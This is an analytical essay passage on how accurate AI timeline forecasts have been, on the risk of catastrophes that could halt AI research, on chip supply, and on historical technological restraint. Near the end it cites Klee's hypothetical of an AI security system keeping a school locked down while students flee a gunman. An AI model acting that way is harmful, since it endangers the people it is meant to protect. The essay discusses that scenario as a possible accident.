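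Armstrong and Sotala had expected AI forecasts to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in thirty years gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a known amount of work, from progress by insight. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take. Forecasters who rely on computing power treat AI as a matter of grind, and Armstrong and Sotala thought these forecasters should first have to show that no new insight is needed.

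The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups. The last column below comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis that cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries.

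| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' forecasts do differ, although the last two medians come from only six people each. The differences don't show that any group is accurate. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guesses that optimists being drawn to the field can make a group's median forecast about two decades earlier. Publicly stated forecasts are also roughly ten years earlier than survey answers from similar people, presumably because people with startling forecasts are more eager to announce them.

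In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues repeat the original finding without the correction. They disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the review and that human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so its summaries of other people's work are worth checking against the originals.

The evidence does not support the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala examined 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the joke were true, older people would also predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

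The other old joke, that AI is always twenty years away, has more support. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, though some similarity is to be expected because most of the predictions were made within the same two decades. The exceptions were the six predictions made before 1980, which all gave AI less time than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time, so the early forecasters probably were more optimistic than later ones.

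Forecasters can keep predicting that strong AI is twenty years away without being biased. Someone who believes it has a 3.4% chance of being built in any given year, if it hasn't been built already, will always place the median twenty years ahead unless they learn something new. But this explanation only applies to forecasters who learned nothing new in all that time.

The record of dated predictions looks so one-sided because strong AI doesn't exist yet, so events can only refute dates that were too early. Someone who predicted in 1970 that it would arrive in 2150 may be just as wrong as Simon was, but nobody can show that yet. For now, forecasts can be shown to be too pessimistic only on smaller milestones, and most of the recent evidence is of that kind.

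### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in four stages from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

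The tournament was mainly meant to estimate long-run dangers, but its 172 questions included near-term ones so that the Forecasting Research Institute could check the answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38. Four of those were about AI tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

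| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this about a 1 in 43 chance, and the experts about 1 in 12. The four misses are not independent evidence, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. It is fairer to count them as one large mistake that both groups made about the speed of progress.

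The experts' better results on AI may not reflect better knowledge of AI. The tournament also asked about climate technology, and both groups overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On these AI and climate questions, the experts expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

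Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did not beat a mechanical forecast, whether it assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such forecasts. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

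### Forecasts since 2025

Forecasters kept erring in the same direction after ChatGPT made the progress hard to overlook. In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI forecasters, and in October 2026 he compared the forecasts with the outcomes. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems from Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

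| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

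Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. He had expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030. His forecast for the time horizon seemed on track, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

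He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread small scores. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, two more doublings would take it to 8% and then 16%, but someone who thinks in percentage points sees a gain of only two points.

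Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons other than ability. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this at first. Sarma and colleagues also cite a test in which GPT-4 guessed the missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Revenue, which is harder to inflate in this way, also exceeded the superforecasters' forecast.

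Forecast dates for strong AI itself moved much earlier over the same years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting AI development, lists the Metaculus community's dates for the first truly general AI. In 2021 the date was 2049, in 2022 it was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033. It has moved much less since then, and in 2026 it stayed between 2030 and 2032.

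### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, erred moderately in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than has occurred. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass people. Todd reports an assessment by AI Futures Project, the authors' own group, that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after it, between the summer of 2027 and early 2028.

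*AI 2027* underestimated AI revenue. Its scenario gives the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many readers had taken it for science fiction.

The grade should be read with some caution, partly because the authors awarded it themselves. The scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they should have expected roughly this result, with actual progress somewhat slower than the scenario. Sarma and colleagues record that Kokotajlo moved his own AGI estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and in 2026 he moved his forecasts earlier again. Most importantly, the grade so far covers only the run-up to the claim that made the scenario famous, that progress will accelerate dramatically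 once AI does the research. The scenario places most of that acceleration in 2027.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest recent miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody has independently validated the solution, and Todd warns that formal validation could take several years. If it is correct, it came less than two years after the survey, rather than the thirty the median researcher expected.

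Other results also support the case. OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems, though few are as famous. Claude reportedly helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is also a Millennium problem. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used that hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight and whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict.

Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict the progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

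The same survey gave 2042 as the date for HLMI, twelve years before the mathematics problem. Respondents evidently thought that a famous open problem was harder for machines than everything human workers do, and if the recent proofs hold, they had the order wrong. They may have underestimated how easy mathematics is for machines, how fast AI in general is advancing, or both. Only faster general progress would bring strong AI closer by a comparable amount, and the survey can't separate the two explanations, so the researchers' date for strong AI isn't necessarily 28 years too late as well.

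### What company leaders got wrong

Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly predicted progress too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September that hadn't happened across the software industry, although AI was soon writing a large share of the code at some companies, including Anthropic.

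A bigger forecast from Anthropic can be checked soon. Also in March 2025, the company told the American government that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Amodei expected models that perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. The date had slipped by up to a year in ten months, a much smaller slip than Simon's or Minsky's. Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too early still seems fair for the past 18 months.

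Being close to the work doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said in a dejected moment that powered flight would take a thousand years, and he and his brother flew in 1903. *If Anyone Builds It* tells this story to discredit confident sceptics, but it also applies to confident builders, since the person best placed to know was wrong about his own invention.

### From a good record to a trustworthy date

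Forecasting a benchmark requires knowing roughly how fast scores are rising and whether the rise will continue. Predicting when strong AI will arrive also requires knowing what level of ability counts as strong AI and how far the measured skills are from everything else people do. In Todd's results, most forecasters underestimated the test scores but were right that the economy would carry on much as before, which shows that accuracy about benchmarks can differ from accuracy about AI's wider effects.

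Sarma and colleagues add that a system that beats people in 80% of domains might be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Predicting FrontierMath scores perfectly would not qualify a forecaster to say which. Still, the recent record is a reason to distrust late dates for AGI that rely on an expected slowdown in 2025 or 2026, though it is a weaker reason to distrust those that rely on AI lacking some ability.

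The tournament is the only direct test of whether short-run accuracy is correlated with any particular view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the chance of various disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither side had a better forecasting record that would be a reason to believe it over the other.

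This finding concerns opinions about disasters, and the institute did not report the same comparison for dates of strong AI. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and so few questions can measure a person's skill only roughly, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will give a better test. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

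A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can show that forecasts of strong AI's arrival are well calibrated, because it happens only once. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a basic limit on the field and warn that calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

A single event can still count for or against a forecaster, by an amount that depends on how confident they were. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of strong AI by the end of 2028 and another gives 10%. If it arrives by then, the first will have given it five times the probability, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the first by five to one. If it doesn't, the second will have given that outcome 90% and the first 50%, so the balance moves towards the second by only 1.8 to one. An early arrival would therefore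 be stronger evidence about whom to trust than another year without strong AI. By the same arithmetic, the absence of strong AI in 1985 counted heavily against anyone who had been 90% sure of Simon's date, but only slightly against anyone who had thought it a fair possibility.

Getting the date wrong also doesn't refute the claim that a technology will come. When Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he was right that they were possible, but he could not have known that the first test was six years away. Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts therefore do little to weaken Chalmers's premise, though they are a problem for any plan that depends on knowing the decade in which strong AI will arrive.

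Sarma and colleagues rate several kinds of evidence by how consistent and independent they are. They give high ratings to trends in computing power, to investment and to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, and a low rating to any specific predicted year. They say the ratings do not measure accuracy, but the order is still reasonable because it puts measured trends above untested predictions.

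### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law began as his observation about chips, but by the 1990s the American semiconductor industry was using it as the baseline for its plans, and every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

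Predictions that strong AI will arrive soon may also help bring it about, by attracting the money and talented people that make larger training runs possible. The companies that announce the earliest dates are often the ones that invest the most, so their spending is weak independent evidence for those dates. This also complicates the praise for company leaders' forecasts, because when a chief executive predicts rapid progress and then spends tens of billions of dollars to produce it, the accuracy of the prediction partly reflects the spending.

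An alarming forecast can also delay strong AI by persuading governments or companies to slow down. Strong AI then arrives later than the forecaster said, and the forecast looks like another that overestimated the pace of progress. But if the forecaster had assumed that nobody would slow down, as AI Futures Project does, there is no fair way to judge whether the forecast was right.

Armstrong and Sotala proposed finding out what a trend depends on by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law did well on this test, since it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The forecasters scored here worked in decades when both conditions held, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely the world is to keep avoiding major catastrophes.

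## How likely is a catastrophe that would stop AI first?

A disaster before strong AI arrives would not necessarily make the claim false. That depends on how long the disaster halts advanced AI research, which is only partly determined by how many people it kills.

| Effect on AI research | What might cause it | Can strong AI still come before severe incapacitation? | Can it still come eventually? |
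|---|---|---|---|
| A delay of a few years | A pandemic like COVID-19, a deep recession, the loss of one country's chip factories | Yes | Yes |
| An interruption of decades | A nuclear war that wrecks the main industrial countries, or a far deadlier pandemic | No | Probably |
| A permanent end | Human extinction, or a collapse from which nobody recovers | No | No |

A delay can falsify a forecast for a particular year, but not either of the other two claims. The boundary between a delay and an interruption isn't sharp, and someone who counts ten lost years as severe incapacitation will think an interruption more likely than someone who requires thirty. To count as an interruption, a catastrophe also has to stop the research everywhere. If a war destroyed the American and European laboratories but left China's working, research would slow down and China would lead it, but strong AI might still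 be built within a decade or two.

### Prinz's two arguments

Jesse Prinz suggests that humanity may destroy itself first, but he also makes a much stranger argument for an early end. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, he argues that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because if it were right, superintelligent machines would probably exist already and we would probably be living in a simulation they had made. Here he draws on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, that advanced civilisations could create so many simulated people that they would far outnumber unsimulated ones. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them.

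Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended and collect the statistics at the end. A simulation nobody is watching poses little danger to its makers, so they would have no need to end it early. Neither philosopher has evidence of what such beings would want, so this is a poor basis for a forecast. Prinz thinks Chalmers's reasoning is faulty, so he isn't committed to the prediction of doom he derives from it.

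The dangers in his more ordinary argument are real, but whether they would strike before strong AI is built depends on how likely they are each year and how long strong AI takes. The objection is strongest against Chalmers's own timescale, because even a small yearly risk adds up over several centuries, and much weaker if strong AI is ten or twenty years away.

### The tournament's estimates

Superforecasters and experts estimated these dangers in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the two groups proved about equally accurate on short-term questions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, which would now mean over 800 million deaths. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for a catastrophe:

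| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% |
| Causes that humans have no part in, such as asteroids | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from famine in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. The two pathogen figures come from a single survey after the tournament, because some funders worried that months of discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

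The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

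Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best tended to give lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known well, so it doesn't show that they understood the dangers better.

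The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement prioritizes preventing human extinction, and people who already worry about extinction have more reason to spend months forecasting it. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

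### Leaving out catastrophes caused by AI

Strong AI would itself cause some of the catastrophes in these totals, so those could happen only after it was built. To estimate the chance that a catastrophe comes first, we have to exclude them.

The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the tournament's AI experts put it at 12%. Subtracting these figures from each group's total for all catastrophes leaves about 6.9% for the superforecasters and 8% for the experts. The gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to about one, so the groups disagree mostly about the risk from AI and only slightly about the risk that something else will stop it.

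The subtraction is only approximate. The 12% comes from 30 specialists in AI, while the 20% is the median for experts from all the tournament's fields. Even within a single group, subtracting one median from another can give the wrong answer. Suppose three people put the risk from AI at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the risk from everything else at 10%, 3% and 4%. Ignoring overlaps, their totals are 11%, 5% and 14%. Subtracting the median for AI (2%) from the median total (11%) gives 9% for everything else, but the median of their estimates for everything else is 4%.

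In this case, other evidence supports the result. Adding the superforecasters' estimates for each cause except AI gives 5.85%, about one percentage point less than subtraction gives. The institute also found that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, as one would expect if AI accounts for most of the gap.

Leaving out every AI catastrophe may exclude slightly too much risk, since a system well short of strong AI could help someone make a pathogen or worsen a crisis between nuclear powers. But most of the AI risk that forecasters had in mind seems to depend on very capable systems. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their answer rose to 1% when they were asked in the survey to assume that cheap AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070. The AI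 experts' answer rose from 2% to 6%.

### About one chance in a thousand per year

A 6.9% chance spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100 is a hazard rate of about 0.09% a year (1 − 0.931^(1/78)). The experts' 8% gives about 0.11%. The superforecasters' total for 2050, excluding AI, is about 3.1% over 28 years, which also gives about 0.11% a year. The rate is therefore roughly 0.1% a year.

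The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, coincidentally used the same number for human extinction, a much worse outcome. It assumed a chance of at most 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century, according to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*. Stern needed a value for an economic model and did not estimate it from evidence. The superforecasters' answers imply, again by subtraction, a roughly 0.6% chance of extinction from causes other than AI by 2100, or less than 0.01% a year.

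Past catastrophes provide a crude check. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and the 1918 influenza killed perhaps 1% to 5%. The fourteenth-century Black Death may be the only event of the past 700 years to have killed more than a tenth of humanity in so short a time. One event in 700 years is a rate of about 0.14% a year. But with only one event to go on, the true rate could be several times higher or many times lower, and medieval plague is a poor guide to the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

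### Older and newer estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate was a 30% chance that wars of all kinds would kill at least a billion people, about 15% of the population at the time. For the same death toll, the median was 10% for nuclear wars, 10% for a single engineered pandemic, and 5% for a natural pandemic. The 30% figure for all wars works out to about 0.4% a year, four times the rate from the tournament.

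Survey respondents also put the chance of extinction at 19%, a figure people still quote. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected people to overrate dangers that came easily to mind. Respondents thought weapons made with molecular nanotechnology were as likely to cause extinction as superintelligent AI, at 5% each. Nanotechnology wasn't one of the main categories of risk in the 2022 tournament.

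In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six, including 10% from AI. That leaves about 7% for everything else, which is close to the tournament's figure but measures a different event. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This definition covers a permanent worldwide tyranny, even one that built strong AI, but not the death of a tenth of humanity if the survivors recovered. Ord therefore considers the worst outcomes far more likely than the superforecasters did.

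Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about which dangers are worst. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3% and the risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. If the superforecasters are right, reducing the danger of nuclear war would do most to keep civilisation intact until AI arrives, but if Ord is right, biosecurity matters much more.

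In a 2024 survey, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, the death of at least 10 million people from nuclear weapons before 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. Participants typically spent nine hours on this survey and a companion one about policy.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024, another group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of a disaster that killed about 10 million or more by 2045. The smaller disaster should be more likely, since any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The groups were not identical and the world had changed, but the estimates are too inconsistent to support a precise hazard rate.

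The rate may be rising, according to newer work on biological risk. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell most of the way back if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. An epidemic of that size would hardly interrupt AI research, and a catastrophe by the tournament's definition would need about 8,000 times as many deaths. Still, the survey suggests that progress towards strong AI can raise the chance of a disaster before strong AI arrives. If so, it is wrong to assume a constant hazard rate.

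Given these estimates, 0.1% a year is a reasonable central value for the chance of a catastrophe on the tournament's scale. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

### Would mass death stop the research?

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might not stop AI research for decades, because the effect depends largely on where people died. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and famine after one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. These figures may be too high, because they assume that international food trade would stop and that countries would adapt only in limited ways. Even so, a war between India and Pakistan could kill far more than a tenth of humanity without any advanced chip factory being bombed.

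The larger war would probably stop AI research in the countries that now lead it, because they would lose cities, power stations and many of their engineers. Whether research continued elsewhere would depend on which countries stayed out of the war. China's laboratories might survive a war between NATO and Russia, but China too would face crop failures and lose trading partners. A government that can barely feed its people has little electricity or money to spare for training models, though it might decide to train them anyway for their military value.

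Past disasters suggest that computing research is fairly resilient. During the Second World War, Britain built the Colossus machines to break German codes and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, although Allied bombs destroyed Konrad Zuse's Z3 computer in Berlin. COVID-19 led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in its first two years, or 0.2% of the world's population. Carmakers ran short of chips, but OpenAI released GPT-3 in the pandemic's first months, and computing companies did well as work and shopping moved online.

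We can't infer much from these cases about a disaster many times worse. The early computers used parts that an ordinary electronics industry could supply, whereas advanced chips now depend on specialised companies in several countries. The pandemic killed mostly older people and left factories intact.

If half of all catastrophes on the tournament's scale stopped research everywhere for decades, a 0.1% hazard of catastrophe would mean a 0.05% hazard of one that stops research. Nobody has a good estimate of that fraction. It should be well above half for a nuclear war among the leading industrial countries and well below half for a famine concentrated in poor ones. Counting only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity also leaves out events that might stop research with fewer deaths.

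### Taiwan and the supply of chips

A war over Taiwan is the clearest way the world could lose chip-making without mass death. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. Most of its advanced factories are on the island, which China claims as its territory. A blockade could close the factories by cutting off fuel and materials, even if nobody attacked them.

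In 2023 William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Estimates of the chance of war vary widely. But if the chance of losing Taiwan's production were only 1% a year, it would still be ten times the rough annual chance that 10% of humanity dies. Treating the two events as equivalent would therefore lead to a badly wrong estimate of how likely strong AI is to come first.

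Existing chips would keep working after an invasion, and companies typically plan to use their servers for five or six years. Losing the supply of new chips would still have a quick effect, because most of the world's AI computing power is new. At the recent growth rate of 2.5x a year, chips sold in the past twelve months would account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Developers could make up for part of the lost growth by switching chips from serving customers to training, and by taking over more of the world's existing chips, which would leave considerably less computing power for everyone else.

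At recent growth rates, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 2.8 years. If the world stopped making AI chips and physical compute stayed fixed, the same increase would take 6.3 years with algorithms improving at their recent pace, or 13 years if a lack of chips for experiments slowed their gains to 1.7x a year. A complete halt in chip production would therefore delay the thousandfold increase by about 3.5 to 10 years.

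The halt would probably be partial. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also make advanced chips, and TSMC has made them in Arizona since late 2024. TSMC's first plant there took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, so determined governments could make real progress on replacing Taiwan's factories within a decade. Their hardest problem might be getting the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which all come from one Dutch company, ASML. If the war left ASML and its suppliers working, the loss of Taiwan would delay strong AI, which could still come before severe incapacitation.

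The main exception is a war that spreads. The United States might fight China to defend Taiwan, and both have nuclear weapons. A nuclear war over Taiwan could interrupt research for decades, but the tournament's nuclear estimates should already include that possibility, so adding it separately would count it twice.

### Recovery after a collapse

If civilisation did collapse, strong AI could still be built later if the survivors rebuilt an industrial society. Ord thinks they probably would. He points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation, and that people in separate parts of the world invented farming and cities independently. In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied disasters that killed from half of humanity to nearly everyone. She concluded that even very large losses were unlikely to lead directly to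 extinction, partly because survivors would still have food stores, tools and written knowledge.

The superforecasters' estimates fit this view. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so they expected about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction. But surviving is much easier than rebuilding an industrial economy, and extinction figures don't count a world where scattered farming communities last for thousands of years.

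The philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he worries that a lack of accessible coal could make it harder. The first industrial societies used coal that lay near the surface, and people have already burned much of it. Survivors might have to industrialise with charcoal, hydroelectric power and whatever they could salvage. MacAskill thinks this may be possible, but he sees the difficulty as one reason to keep some easily mined coal in the ground.

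The collapse would count as a severe incapacitation even if humanity later recovered, so recovery would not change which happens first. It would only affect whether the collapse belongs in the second or third row of the table of severity levels.

Survivors would not have to repeat all the earlier research. Papers, code and perhaps trained models could survive in print or in storage, and people who know that a method works can avoid decades of failed attempts. Chipmaking would be harder to recover, because much of what experienced workers know isn't written down. Even in peacetime, TSMC had to send technicians from Taiwan to get its Arizona plant running. A society without such workers would have to train new ones, and would first need reliable electricity, very pure chemicals and enough surplus food to feed a large workforce that didn't farm.

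## Could strong AI fail to arrive without a catastrophe?

A rich and peaceful world might never get strong AI, either because nobody manages to build it or because people decide not to. Chalmers would count that decision as a defeater, so it wouldn't refute his premise, though it would refute a forecast that someone will build strong AI.

### Do people build whatever they can?

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009) holds that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless research and development effectively cease. Better instruments and knowledge from other fields make progress easier even in a neglected field, until a tiny effort is enough to succeed. If every government stopped funding AI, for example, advances in chips and brain scanning would keep making it easier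 to build for anyone who still wanted to try.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that endless effort never achieves it. Or people might never develop a technology that was within their reach, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on strong AI in an otherwise inventive world would be a counterexample of the second kind, so using the conjecture to show that a ban must fail assumes the conclusion. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it would still be true if strong AI took ten thousand years.

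A narrower argument, usually made about this century, relies on incentives. AI that can do most human work would be worth an enormous amount to companies and armies, and each fears that a rival will get it first. More actors should also become able to build it as methods leak and computing gets cheaper, and some will be reckless or will think the danger exaggerated. If twenty actors could build strong AI and each had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all twenty would hold back would be about 12%.

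That calculation treats their decisions as independent, but a treaty would be an attempt to make them hold back together. The argument therefore assumes that coordination will fail, that the incentives will stay strong, and that the ability to build AI will spread. The incentives are clear. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The spread is less certain, because the leading models have become more expensive to train and only a few companies can afford to train one.

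### Technologies that people held back

Human cloning is the best example of lasting restraint. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have done it since. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology is no longer an obvious obstacle. But companies and armies have little to gain from cloning a child, so the bans have faced little pressure.

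Taboos can also fail because of one person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, which most of his profession considered unacceptable. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice has not spread. A taboo on editing embryos can still prevent most cases after one violation, but a taboo on strong AI would fail completely the first time someone built it.

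*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, adds the example of airships, which had no future after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. But airlines were already replacing them with aeroplanes. People who want to stop short of strong AI sometimes propose a similar substitute, powerful but narrow tools that would supply much of the benefit. How well that would work depends on how much more a general system could earn than the narrow ones.

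Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because it was valuable and a large industry was already selling it. In *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, Trevor Klee bases his argument on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but about 200,000 people protested in New York that September, and American regulators approved no new reactors until 2012, although electricity sales roughly doubled over that period. Klee expects a similar accident with AI before it reaches human level. In one of his scenarios, an AI security system keeps a school in lockdown while students are trying to escape a gunman. Regulators would then make new models as slow and expensive to develop as new drugs, or even new nuclear plants, which would delay AGI by decades.

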